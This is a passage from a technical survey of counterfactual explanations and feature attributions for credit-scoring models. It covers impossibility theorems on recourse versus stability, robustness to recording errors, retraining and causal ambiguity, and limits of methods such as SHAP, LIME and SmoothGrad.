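The lender could avoid the jump by advising people to raise both features by the smaller of their two gaps. Both applicants would then get the vector (10, 10). The smaller gap never changes by more than a person's features do, so this advice is Lipschitz continuous.

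Raising both features by 10 is also a longer change. The vector (10, 10) has length 14.1, 41% more than the 10 that either change would take alone. The lender could limit the extra distance to people whose gaps are nearly equal by turning the advice gradually from income to savings between the two groups. But the advice must still pass through the direction that raises both features equally, and anyone who gets that direction has to go 41% further than necessary.

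Now suppose nobody can move more than 12. A person at (40, 40) can still get approved by closing either gap. But if she follows the stable advice and raises both features equally, she reaches only about (48.5, 48.5), and the lender refuses her again.

No other continuous advice would work either. With a reach of 12 and a gap of 10, a person can close the income gap only if she moves within about 34 degrees of the direction that raises income alone. To close the savings gap, she must move within about 34 degrees of the direction that raises savings alone. These two directions are 90 degrees apart, so there are about 23 degrees between the two ranges in which she can close neither gap.

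The advice must jump somewhere along the line of people from (40, 37) to (40, 40) and then to (37, 40). The person at (40, 37) is 13 short on savings, which is beyond her reach, so her vector must point towards more income. The person at (37, 40) is 13 short on income, so his must point towards more savings. Everyone on the line is exactly 10 short on one feature and at least 10 short on the other. They all have recourse, so none of their vectors can be zero or point between the two ranges. A direction that changes gradually can't get from one range to the other without passing through directions that fail.

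The two ranges merge for people who can reach the corner at (50, 50), which is possible when their two gaps are equal and each is at most about 8.5. The lender could give these people a blend of the two changes, but a blend doesn't help people further away.

Shortening the reach doesn't remove the conflict here, although it did for the refused band and the refused disc. However short the reach, some people can only just close either gap, while some of their neighbours can close one but not the other. So if income and savings can take any value from zero upwards, the conflict exists for every positive reach below 50. With a reach of 50 or more, the lender can advise everyone to raise their income to £50,000.

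### Four ways for advice to fail

Studies of whether counterfactual explanations are robust deal with at least four different failures:

- **Jumping advice:** two similar people get very different recommendations, although each recommendation may work for the person who gets it.
- **Recording errors:** the lender has a slightly wrong value for one of the applicant's features, so she follows the advice exactly and still falls short.
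- **Retraining:** the lender updates its model while the applicant is making the change, and the new model refuses her.
- **Misjudged causes:** the lender is wrong about how changing one feature affects the others, so the applicant doesn't end up where the lender expected.

The impossibility theorem predicts only the jumps. It assumes that there is a single model that doesn't change, that the lender knows people's features exactly, and that a person who aims for a reachable input y arrives at y.

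The other failures can occur even when the advice never changes abruptly between similar applicants. Under the linear score from the beginning, the applicant at (30, 5) gets the advice (1, −2), which brings her score to exactly zero. If she actually earns £29,900, the same change brings her score to −0.1 and the lender refuses her again. Similar applicants get almost identical advice, which is just as fragile.

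Protecting advice against recording errors can also make the explanations given to similar people slightly more different. The lender with the income-or-savings rule could ask people to raise income or savings by £11,000 instead of £10,000. The advice would then still work despite an error of up to £1,000, but the vectors for the two similar applicants would be 15.6 apart instead of 14.1 (in thousands of pounds).

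### How far counterfactuals move

Artelt and colleagues studied the distance between the counterfactual for a person and the counterfactual for a slightly altered copy of that person. They first proved a general limit. If the copy is at most ε from the original, and the original is a distance D from her closest counterfactual, then the two counterfactuals are at most

2ε + 2D

apart. The copy could use the original's counterfactual, which is at most ε + D away. The copy's own closest counterfactual is no further away than that, so the two counterfactuals can be at most twice this distance apart.

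The limit implies that large jumps can affect only people who are far from approval. The actual distance between two people's counterfactuals can come close to the limit. For the earlier applicants for loans of £14,900 and £15,100, the counterfactuals are £10,000 apart and the limit is £10,200.

For linear classifiers, Artelt and colleagues calculated how far a person's counterfactual moves when every feature gets independent random noise with variance 1. With d features, the average squared distance is d − 1. They call this a "curse of dimensionality" because it grows with the number of features. But the noise moves the person by an average squared distance of d, so the counterfactual moves slightly less than the person does. This agrees with the earlier result that the closest counterfactual never jumps when the approved region is convex.

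The same question arises with their experiments, which used three public datasets (wine, breast cancer and handwritten digits) and three kinds of classifier: softmax regression (a version of logistic regression for several classes), decision trees, and a method that compares each input with stored prototypes. They added noise with variance 1 to every feature of each test case and measured how far the counterfactual moved by summing the absolute changes in all features.

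They also tested "plausible" counterfactuals, which must lie where examples of the wanted class are common enough. The last two columns of the table give the range of their median results across the three classifiers. The noise column is this report's own calculation, based on the average size of such noise (about 0.8 per feature) and the number of features in each dataset (13 for wine, 30 for breast cancer and 64 for the digits).

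| Dataset | Average movement from the noise alone | Movement of the closest counterfactual | Movement of the plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.4 | 9.25 to 10.16 | 1.74 to 2.42 |
| Breast cancer | 23.9 | 23.34 to 24.05 | 21.42 to 23.11 |
| Handwritten digits | 51.1 | 53.71 to 57.66 | 48.78 to 49.46 |

On the wine and breast cancer datasets, the closest counterfactual moved about as far as the noise had moved the input, as one would expect if the two moved together. On the digits dataset, it moved somewhat farther. Some of that movement may be jumps, but the noise is too large to tell how many. A test for jumps would need much smaller noise, so that a large movement of the counterfactual would stand out.

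Plausible counterfactuals moved less in every comparison, by 74% to 83% on the wine dataset but by only 4% to 14% on the other two. One likely reason is that the rule places many people's counterfactuals in the same small region. The tradeoff is greater distance, because a plausible counterfactual can't be closer than the closest one. Jumps can also still happen. If typical approved applicants form two separate groups, one with high incomes and one with high savings, somebody between the groups will be equally far from both, and a small change in their details can move their counterfactual from one group to the other.

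### Errors in the lender's records

The closest counterfactual, the smallest change that would reverse the decision, is especially vulnerable to errors in recording a person's features. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) proves that an arbitrarily small error can make it fail.

When people can change each feature separately, the argument is short. Let θ be the cheapest change that gets a person at x approved. A slightly smaller change in the same direction, tθ with t just below 1, would cost less. It can't lead to approval, or θ would not be the cheapest. Now suppose that the lender recorded x but the applicant's true features are x − (1 − t)θ. After she makes the full change, she is at

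x − (1 − t)θ + θ = x + tθ,

where the model refuses her. By choosing t close enough to 1, one can make the error as small as one likes.

The theorem assumes that people can always make part of a permitted change, which isn't true of features such as having a guarantor. It also requires a strictly convex cost. Ordinary distance isn't strictly convex, because it grows at a constant rate in any one direction, but the argument only requires that a shorter step in the same direction cost less.

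Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on five datasets: two on reoffending, one on adults' incomes, one on German credit applicants and a partly artificial one on loans. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each. For people the model refused, they computed a small change that would reverse the decision. Then they searched for the smallest alteration to a person's starting features that would make the recommended change fail. Alterations of between 0.01 and 0.000001 standard deviations were enough. In the income dataset, age has a standard deviation of 13.6 years, so the range is about 50 days to about seven minutes.

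Linear models gave the most fragile advice. The smallest change that reverses their decision is easy to compute exactly, so the advice takes a person only as far as the threshold, whereas a search on a neural network usually stops at a less precise solution. The experiment looked for the most harmful error, but ordinary errors can also make the advice fail. If a person's target lies exactly on a straight boundary, and errors in opposite directions are equally likely, about half of all errors will keep her from reaching the boundary, however small they are.

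Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a study by Virgolin and Fracaros as the closest to their own. That study also considers harmful errors in a person's features, and it uses an evolutionary algorithm to find recourse that still works despite these errors when the model is a random forest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also cite work by Pawelczyk and colleagues on how often random errors make recourse fail.

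A lender with a linear score can protect people against errors by calculating the advice as if the threshold were higher. When people can change every feature separately, the threshold must rise by the size of the largest expected error times the length of the weight vector. For the applicant at (30, 5), the weights are (1, −2), with length 2.24, so guarding against errors of up to 0.1 raises the threshold by 0.22. The lender would then advise her to earn £1,045 more and owe £2,089 less, instead of £1,000 more and £2,000 less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found no error within the chosen limit that broke such advice in their experiments with linear models. Their method for neural networks worked for errors of up to 0.01 standard deviations, but some of its advice failed at 0.1 and 0.5.

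Sometimes there is no room for a safety margin. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that everyone may have recourse while nobody has recourse that survives errors, even if people can change every feature. A borrower in the study by Cheon and colleagues has a mild version of this problem. The model would approve her at a credit utilisation between 65.1% and 67.7%, so if she aims for the middle of that range, an error of more than 1.3 percentage points in either direction makes the advice fail.

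A lender could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of a bank that promises a loan to someone who increases her savings by a set amount. By the time she has done so, her working hours have fallen, and the model still predicts that she will default. If the bank keeps its promise, it may lose money and she may go bankrupt. If it breaks the promise, she has saved for nothing. They therefore prefer advice that allows for errors from the start, though they note that it requires a larger change from the applicant.

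Lenders can take on some of this burden by training models to behave almost linearly around each person and to rely less on features that people can't change. In experiments, this increased the share of people for whom researchers found recourse that survived an error of 0.1 standard deviations. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the five datasets and did not fall on the others.

### Retraining the model

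Data often support many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions for the same person. Researchers call these models a Rashomon set. If a lender retrains its model, it may get a different one from the set, and an applicant who made the changes needed for approval under the old model may be rejected under the new one.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, developed a method that looks for the closest counterfactual that every model in an approximate Rashomon set would approve. For a linear model, let w be the best weights and t the approval threshold. A counterfactual x is safe if

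w · x − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ t.

Here ε is how much worse a replacement model may do than the best model on the training objective, which combines prediction errors with a penalty on large weights. The matrix H describes how quickly that objective worsens as the weights move away from w. The square root is therefore large for an applicant whose score depends on weights that the data don't determine well, so she needs a larger margin.

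Turbal and colleagues prove that, except in degenerate cases, a refused person's distance to the closest safe counterfactual strictly increases with ε. The first lender gives a simpler example. Suppose retraining may change its weight on debt, which is now 2. The applicant at (30, 5) has to move 2.24 for the current model to approve her. She has to move 2.36 if the advice must work for every weight from 2 to 2.1, and 2.48 if it must work for every weight from 2 to 2.2.

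For linear models, advice that stays valid after retraining need not differ sharply between similar people. The inputs that get approval from all the models form a convex region, and Turbal and colleagues prove that the closest counterfactual therefore moves no further than the person does. For neural networks, their method applies the same calculation to the values in the last hidden layer. A convex region in that layer may correspond to a non-convex region of inputs, so neither the result on stability nor the one on distance holds for the person's own features. The advice is still valid for every model in the approximate set.

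Turbal and colleagues counted a counterfactual as robust to retraining only if every model in a test group approved it. They tested neural networks on a credit dataset from FICO, an American credit scoring company. When the test models were retrained with different random numbers, all of the team's counterfactuals passed, at an average distance of 3.53. An earlier method, T:Rex, achieved 83% at a distance of 3.12. When the team instead disturbed the model's weights in harmful directions, all of its counterfactuals still passed, at a distance of 5.06, but none from T:Rex did, at 2.77. On German Credit, both methods did almost equally well at similar distances. The team had tuned every method to produce valid and robust advice rather than short changes, so the figures don't show the shortest distance at which each could succeed.

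Some of the extra distance in such comparisons may come from poor search. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, scored advice that has to survive a limited change in the model's weights. The score, where lower is better, adds the weighted size of the recommended change to a penalty for a low predicted chance of approval under the worst allowed model. For logistic regression on German Credit, with the higher of two weightings on the size of the change, their method's score rose from 0.68 to 0.85 when the total allowed change in the model's weights rose from 0.1 to 0.5. ROAR, an established method that doesn't guarantee the best solution, scored 0.83 and 1.03. On a dataset of small business loans, their method's score rose only from 0.27 to 0.32, while ROAR's rose from 0.44 to 1.25, with a very large spread.

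Kyaw and colleagues claim that their algorithm finds the best solution for generalized linear models under several ways of measuring the change in the weights. They assume that the worst new model differs from the old one in a single weight. This is correct for total absolute change, the measure used in these figures, but not for straight-line distance, where the worst change is usually spread over several weights.

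A larger margin doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the income-or-savings lender is choosing between two equally accurate replacement models, one that uses only income and one that uses only savings. A person at (40, 40) can satisfy both only by reaching (50, 50). With a reach of 12, she can satisfy either model but not both. Advice to raise both features would have prevented the jump and protected her against the choice of model, but she can't raise both far enough.

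Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, notes that the regions different models approve may not overlap at all, in which case no change, however large, would satisfy every model. Jabbari's algorithm works on groups of models that can mix linear models, neural networks and decision trees. It repeatedly looks for the best change within a limit on how much a person can change, then gives more weight to the models that respond to it least favourably. In the experiments, raising the limit generally helped more people, but requiring approval from a more diverse group of models could substantially reduce the number who succeeded.

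### Misjudging causes

People often can't change one feature without changing others. Taking a better-paid job may also increase someone's savings, while paying off a loan may reduce them. A lender can represent such effects with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. Fokkema and colleagues expect their impossibility theorem to cover many causal models, but it would still be about jumps in the advice, not mistakes in the graph.

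Such mistakes are hard to avoid, because the same data can fit several causal graphs whose arrows point in different directions. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose lender can't tell from the data whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either graph fails under the other. A slightly harder action, which sets both savings and debt directly, works under both, because it doesn't matter which affects the other.

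Li and colleagues also prove that there may be no action that works under every graph, even when a person has recourse under some of them. Suppose a lender's model uses only debt, and the applicant can directly change only her savings. In one graph, saving reduces debt, so she can get approved by saving more. In the other, debt prevents saving, so extra savings don't change her debt and nothing she can do will help. The lender then has no advice that works under both graphs, even though saving may in fact work.

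The researchers illustrated this with 20 features, only one of which people could change, and 20 graphs that fitted the data equally well. They chose the model and the order of the graphs so that each added graph could rule out more actions. Their methods found an action for all 100 people when they considered up to 15 graphs. With all 20, the methods found an action for everyone if it had to work under 60% of the graphs, but for only 95 people at 80% and 38 at 90%.

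Relaxing the requirement gives more people advice, but the advice may be worse. In another test with 20 features, Li and colleagues estimated from data how strongly the features affected one another, then checked each recommendation against the true causal model. When an action had to work under every graph, they found one for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. With a weaker requirement, they found actions for 436 people, but these worked for only 184. The number of people given an action that didn't work rose from 90 to 252.

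## No free lunch: explanations as local approximations of a model

Many explanation methods describe how a model behaves near one person, without advising her. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to the lender's scores for variations on one applicant. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that seven other popular methods do something similar. They also proved that if a class of models is too simple to reproduce the lender's model, no description from that class can be accurate everywhere. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem. It limits the accuracy of descriptions, so it is separate from the conflict between recourse and stability, which concerns advice.

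### Fitting a simple model near one person

To explain a model f at an input x, Han and colleagues first choose a class G of simple models, usually the linear ones. They then choose a neighbourhood Z, which is a random way of altering x, and a loss ℓ(f, g, z), which measures how badly a simple model g matches f at an altered input z. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss:

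g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, z)], with z drawn from Z.

Local function approximation explains a model f with another model, g, that approximates f in a neighbourhood of an input. The average loss between them must be zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. If g is linear, its coefficients are the attribution.

Each of the eight methods uses one of two losses. Squared error is the squared difference between the scores of f and g, and gradient matching is the squared distance between their gradients. A perfect gradient match gives f and g the same slopes, but their scores may still differ by a constant.

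Gradient × Input multiplies the slope for each feature by that feature's value. KernelSHAP is a common way to estimate SHAP values. Occlusion sets one feature to zero and records how much the score changes.

| Method | Neighbourhood of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus normally distributed noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normally distributed noise | gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | x plus normally distributed noise that shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
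| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | x times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, where copies closer to x count more | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted by a formula from Shapley values | squared error |
| Occlusion | x with one random feature set to zero | squared error, for the change in score |

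SmoothGrad is the easiest case to check. A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so gradient matching selects the w with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients of f at the noisy copies of x. That w is the mean of those gradients, which is SmoothGrad's attribution.

For Integrated Gradients, the altered inputs lie on the straight line from a baseline of zero to x. The fit matches slopes with respect to the random multiplier, which multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value.

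Some methods don't fit the framework. DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, so its attributions can't be approximations of that function.

### Accurate nearby, inaccurate further away

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, and let

d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over z in X of ℓ(f, g, z) ).

Each simple model in G has a largest loss over X, and d(f, G) is the smallest of these largest losses. It is zero if G contains f.

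By the no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 3 in the paper), if an explanation g* of f at x has loss at most ε everywhere in a neighbourhood Z₁ of x, then there is another neighbourhood of x, Z₂, in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

Let z be the input in X at which g* has its largest loss, and let Z₂ consist of random points on the line from x to z. This neighbourhood includes z, so the largest loss of g* in Z₂ equals its largest loss in X. That loss is at least d(f, G), because g* is a simple model and no simple model has a largest loss in X below d(f, G).

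For an example that isn't in the paper, take f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, let G contain all straight lines, and measure loss by absolute error. The flat line at 1/2 has a largest error of 1/2, which occurs at −1, 0 and 1. No line does better. A line with errors below 1/2 at both ends must be above 1/2 at −1 and 1, and therefore also at 0. The parabola is zero there, so the line's error exceeds 1/2, and d(f, G) = 1/2.

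The tangent at 0 is the flat line at zero, so its error is x². This is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of zero, but it reaches 1 at both ends of the interval. The tangent is therefore much better close to zero, while the line at 1/2 is better near the ends. The proof would choose one of the ends as z, and the neighbourhood Z₂ would run from 0 to that end. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

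The example supports this conclusion, but the theorem is quite weak. The proof never uses ε, so g* doesn't have to be accurate anywhere. The neighbourhood Z₂ may stretch across the whole domain, so an explanation that fails there may still be accurate at every distance that matters to the applicant. The theorem is also about the largest loss, while Han and colleagues choose explanations by average loss. On the line from 0 to 1, the tangent's average error is only 1/3, which is less than d(f, G). The average error would be large too only if the neighbourhood were concentrated near the far end.

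If f is linear and G contains all linear models, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. A single explanation can then match f exactly in every neighbourhood.

### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues turn this special case into a test. A method passes if, whenever f is itself one of the simple models, the fit returns f for some neighbourhood of the type the method uses.

On the first lender's linear score, SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient pass because they return the true weights, (1, −2). Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input fail, since they return each weight multiplied by the applicant's feature value, (30, −10). LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion fail in the same way in the versions Han and colleagues study, which set features to zero to switch them off instead of fitting a line to income and debt themselves.

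They point out that a small change to the loss would repair Integrated Gradients by removing the multiplication by the feature's value. A similar change helps LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion with linear models but isn't always enough when the simple models are curved. If f(x) = sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π, f is zero both at x and at zero, so a method that compares only these two inputs gets a difference of zero, whatever w is.

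For features that vary continuously, Han and colleagues therefore recommend SmoothGrad, C-LIME, plain gradients or the repaired versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion. None of the eight methods suits features with several discrete values, such as the number of credit cards a person has, so they suggest designing a new method with a suitable neighbourhood. The user still has to decide how large the neighbourhood should be.

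They tested their theory on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 observations, each with 20 features of a country and its life expectancy. The other, the HELOC credit data, has 9,871 applications with 24 features each. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and neural networks with three, five and eight hidden layers. On HELOC, the regression was 74% accurate on new cases and each network was 75% accurate.

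The researchers explained the predictions for 100 random test cases, using 1,000 altered inputs for each method that needed them. Each method's standard software gave explanations very similar to those from the matching local fit. With linear regression on the life expectancy data, SmoothGrad and plain gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input recovered the weights multiplied by the feature values, as the theory predicts.

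In a third experiment, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. A good ranking should produce only a small change. The methods that multiply by feature values did best when these features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when normally distributed noise was added. A lender that compares explanation methods can therefore influence which one scores best by choosing how to alter the features.

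Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of the no-free-lunch theorem, but they report the same pattern for linear regression, where the theorem guarantees nothing. A simpler explanation is that the two tests measure different kinds of importance. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear score by the weight times the feature's value, while adding noise changes it by the weight times the noise. The tests would therefore disagree even if every method described the model perfectly.

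### How far the person can move

An applicant who wants recourse needs to know how the model behaves across the full range of changes she can make. An explanation fitted to a much smaller neighbourhood can mislead her even if it matches the model almost perfectly there.

Suppose the score is f(x) = x³ − x, and a person at zero wants to gain 1 point and can move by at most 2. The slope at zero is −1, which a reader would take as advice to move left. But moving left can raise her score by at most 0.385, while she can gain the point by moving about 1.32 to the right.

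A wider neighbourhood would help her. If the altered inputs are evenly spread from −r to r, the line with the smallest average squared error has the slope

0.6r² − 1.

With r = 0.1, this is −0.994, which still points the wrong way. It becomes positive when r exceeds about 1.29, and it is 1.4 when r equals her reach of 2. So matching the neighbourhood to the person's reach is a sensible precaution, and it gives the right advice here.

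It doesn't help on the parabola f(x) = x². Let the altered inputs be x + ξ, where ξ is random noise that is equally likely to be positive or negative at every size. With squared error, the slope of the best line is the covariance of ξ and (x + ξ)² divided by the variance of ξ. This gives

(2x E[ξ²] + E[ξ³]) / E[ξ²] = 2x,

because E[ξ³] is zero for symmetric noise. The slope is the same whether the neighbourhood is tiny or much wider than the person's reach. At x = 0 it is always zero, which gives the person there no direction.

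A lender could use a one-sided neighbourhood instead. If people can move by 2 and the altered inputs are evenly spread from x to x + 2, the slope is 2x + 2. The person at zero now gets a positive number and can succeed by following it. But the explanations now fail for other people. The person at −1 gets zero, and those between −1 and −0.75 get positive numbers although they can gain a point only by moving left.

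Theorem 4 shows that no choice of width or shape can fix this for every model. If everyone's neighbourhood has the same shape, a linear fit with squared error changes continuously with x on the valley used to prove that theorem, so it must fail to give recourse to someone there. A lender could vary the shape from person to person, but advice that works for everyone in the valley must change discontinuously.

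The rule for choosing methods doesn't detect this problem either, since SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass its test.

### Why neither theorem implies the other

The no-free-lunch theorem is about how accurately one person's explanation describes the model in different neighbourhoods. It doesn't compare explanations for different people, so it doesn't determine whether explanations change abruptly between similar people. Theorem 4 is about the directions that different people receive, and it doesn't require those directions to describe the model accurately.

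The score f(x) = x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 shows that the two results differ. No straight line fits this score everywhere, and the best one, with slope 3/4, is off by as much as 1/4, so the no-free-lunch theorem limits every linear explanation of it. But raising x always raises the score, so the constant attribution 1 gives recourse to everyone who wants a higher score and can get one, and it is stable because it is the same for every x.

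If the class of simple models includes quadratic functions, the explanation for the parabola can be x² itself, which is accurate in every neighbourhood, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply any error. But recourse and stability still conflict for any method that must reduce the explanation to one vector for each person, even if the lender knows the model perfectly.

An attribution can also be inaccurate for a single person and still provide recourse. At x = 1 on the parabola, the slope is 2, so an attribution of 1,000 is a terrible estimate, but it has the right sign and following it still provides recourse.

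### Attributions that add up to the score

An axiom that the designers of SHAP and Integrated Gradients regard as an advantage also limits these methods in another way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. Completeness again means that the attributions add up to f(x) minus the baseline's score, but the baseline's score may now be an average over many inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

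The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from a feature's attribution about how the score responds to that feature within a distance δ of its current value. The reader could be trying to distinguish any two kinds of behaviour, such as a rising score and a falling one. The theorem requires the baseline to have some weight outside this interval. It also requires the class of possible models to include models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

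Completeness causes the difficulty because the attribution depends on the score at the baseline, which may be far from the person. Take one feature, a person at x = 2, a baseline of 0 and a δ of 0.5. One model has the score f(y) = y between 1.5 and 2.5 and a score of −1 at the baseline. Another has f(y) = −y in the same interval and a score of −5 at the baseline, with straight lines filling the gaps. The first score rises near the person and the second falls, but both attributions are 3:

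2 − (−1) = 3 and −2 − (−5) = 3.

Suppose a reader who sees an attribution of 3 concludes with probability h that the score is rising. She is right about the first model with probability h and about the second with probability 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if she ignored the attribution and guessed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can build such a pair of models for any two kinds of local behaviour and any attribution value. They call the lowest probabilities of being right under each of the two hypotheses specificity and sensitivity, and the sum of the two can't exceed 1.

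They apply this to recourse by asking whether raising a feature by up to δ gives a higher average score than lowering it by up to δ. Under the theorem's conditions, no reading of a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better answer than guessing. Answering this question is simpler than giving recourse in the sense of Theorem 4, since the reader doesn't need to know whether any change would be large enough. The plain gradient isn't complete, and they prove that it reliably shows whether the score is sensitive to a feature for small enough changes.

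SHAP can do no better than guessing in the worst case over a rich class of models, but it may do better on the models that lenders actually train. To study average performance, Bilodeau and colleagues considered models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from the standard normal distribution. They state that a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these models. But if n = 2 and the baseline is fixed at 0.87, which meets their stated conditions, the sign is wrong for only about 1% of models. The claim therefore needs a further condition on the baseline, such as an average of zero. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the sign is wrong for about 31% of models.

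They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each, they trained 10 neural networks and explained 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded whether higher or lower values gave a better average output. They then checked how well a cut-off on the attribution predicted which direction was better. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

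SHAP may have done poorly partly because of how its values were interpreted in the experiment. With a cut-off at zero, the first applicant's SHAP value of −10 for income would count as a reason to earn less. But a reader who knew that the lender's score was linear could divide that value by her income minus the average, which is also −10, and recover the correct weight of 1. No such correction exists for the rich classes in the theorem.

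Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In one example with 10 features, the task is to detect whether changing the features by 5% could change the output by more than 1%. If the output changes no faster than the input, about 20,000 queries give a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. A lender can easily run its own model that often. A search for a counterfactual also queries the model directly.

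Their theorem doesn't cover such a search. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that Bilodeau and colleagues reach much more general conclusions, but point out that completeness excludes all the counterfactual methods commonly used for recourse. The first applicant's counterfactual vector, (1, −2), adds up to −1. Completeness would require a sum of 20 with a baseline of no income and no debt, or −12 with the average applicant as the baseline. A counterfactual need not add up to either number, because it describes a change to her features.

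Bilodeau and colleagues describe the conflict between recourse and stability as a failure near the decision boundary, whereas their own result applies at any input. The contrast is fair, but "boundary" is misleading, because for the lender who refuses loans between £10,000 and £20,000, the advice has to switch near the middle of that range, where applicants are farthest from approval.

Correlated features cause problems even for simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can't represent certain very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, but attributions to groups of features can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that some are close to linear combinations of others. Its proof relies on different models fitting the data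 about equally well, so it concerns a different problem from jumps between similar people.

### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. They take every model that could have produced the applicant's score and keep those that would also have produced her explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining class has lower Rademacher complexity, meaning it is less able to fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Both become informative for sufficiently restricted classes, such as functions whose gradients are limited in size and change slowly, or trees of limited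 depth. A counterfactual that is just some approved input is uninformative if the model could be any continuous function, but the closest counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that the model refuses everyone nearer to the applicant. Stability can also make a gradient informative, provided the size of the model's gradients is limited and the lender guarantees how slowly the gradient changes within a stated distance.

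The table compares these two limits with the theorems on recourse and on local approximation.

| Result | Methods covered | Models covered | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fokkema and colleagues | every method that gives each person one vector | at least one continuous model for each reach and goal | giving recourse without jumps |
| Han and colleagues | every explanation from a chosen class of simple models | every model outside that class | accuracy in every neighbourhood |
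| Bilodeau and colleagues | complete and linear attributions, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients | fairly rich classes, including moderately large neural networks | a guarantee of inferring local behaviour better than by guessing |
| Günther and colleagues | gradients, SHAP, some rule-based explanations and counterfactuals that needn't be closest | very large classes, which differ by method | narrowing down which model the lender uses |

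Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for auditing unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This is a reasonable demand from an auditor, who needs to learn about decisions other than the one explained. An applicant who wants a loan needs much less. A counterfactual that names one approved input she can reach tells her how to get the loan, even though it may reveal almost nothing about the rest of the model.

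## Which requirement to relax, and what each choice costs

When recourse and stability conflict for a lender's model, the lender has to give up part of one or the other. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come first. People ask for this kind of explanation to change the decision, so one that can't help them do that fails at its main purpose, however stable it is. Stability is still worth keeping where possible, because explanations shouldn't change more than necessary. A lender could instead favor stability, for example by using SmoothGrad, but then some applicants who have recourse might get no usable direction.

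### Stability as equal treatment

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, give two reasons for wanting stability. Similar people expect similar explanations, and a developer can manipulate some unstable methods to offer better explanations to particular groups. Both reasons apply even when the advice works. If two applicants with nearly the same finances both get advice that leads to a loan, but one applicant's route is much harder, the lender has treated that applicant worse.

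Equal treatment can also be too strict a requirement. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) studies methods that return sets of counterfactuals. One of its axioms, Equivalence, requires everyone who gets the same decision to get the same explanations. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can satisfy Equivalence for every model and also always give a person at least one non-empty explanation made up only of feature values they don't already have.

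Suppose a lender approves only people with both high income and high savings. Some refused applicants have high income but low savings, and others have high savings but low income. Together they cover every value of both features, so no single value would be a change for all refused applicants. Continuity is a much weaker requirement, since it only compares people who are almost identical. In Amgoud and Cooper's setting, each feature has finitely many values, so their theorem isn't about discontinuity.

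### Does recourse make people better off?

The argument for putting recourse first depends on recourse being good for people. In *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) question this by asking what happens to a classifier's error rate when refused people follow their counterfactuals.

In the paper's setting, a lender makes a mistake when it approves someone who would default or refuses someone who would repay. People who accept recourse move to the closest approved point, which lies on the decision boundary. In the "compliant" case, they become as likely to repay as people who already had those features. In the "defiant" case, their features change but their chance of repaying doesn't. The paper's example of a defiant change is taking cough drops, which may change a prediction of Covid based on symptoms but doesn't affect the infection.

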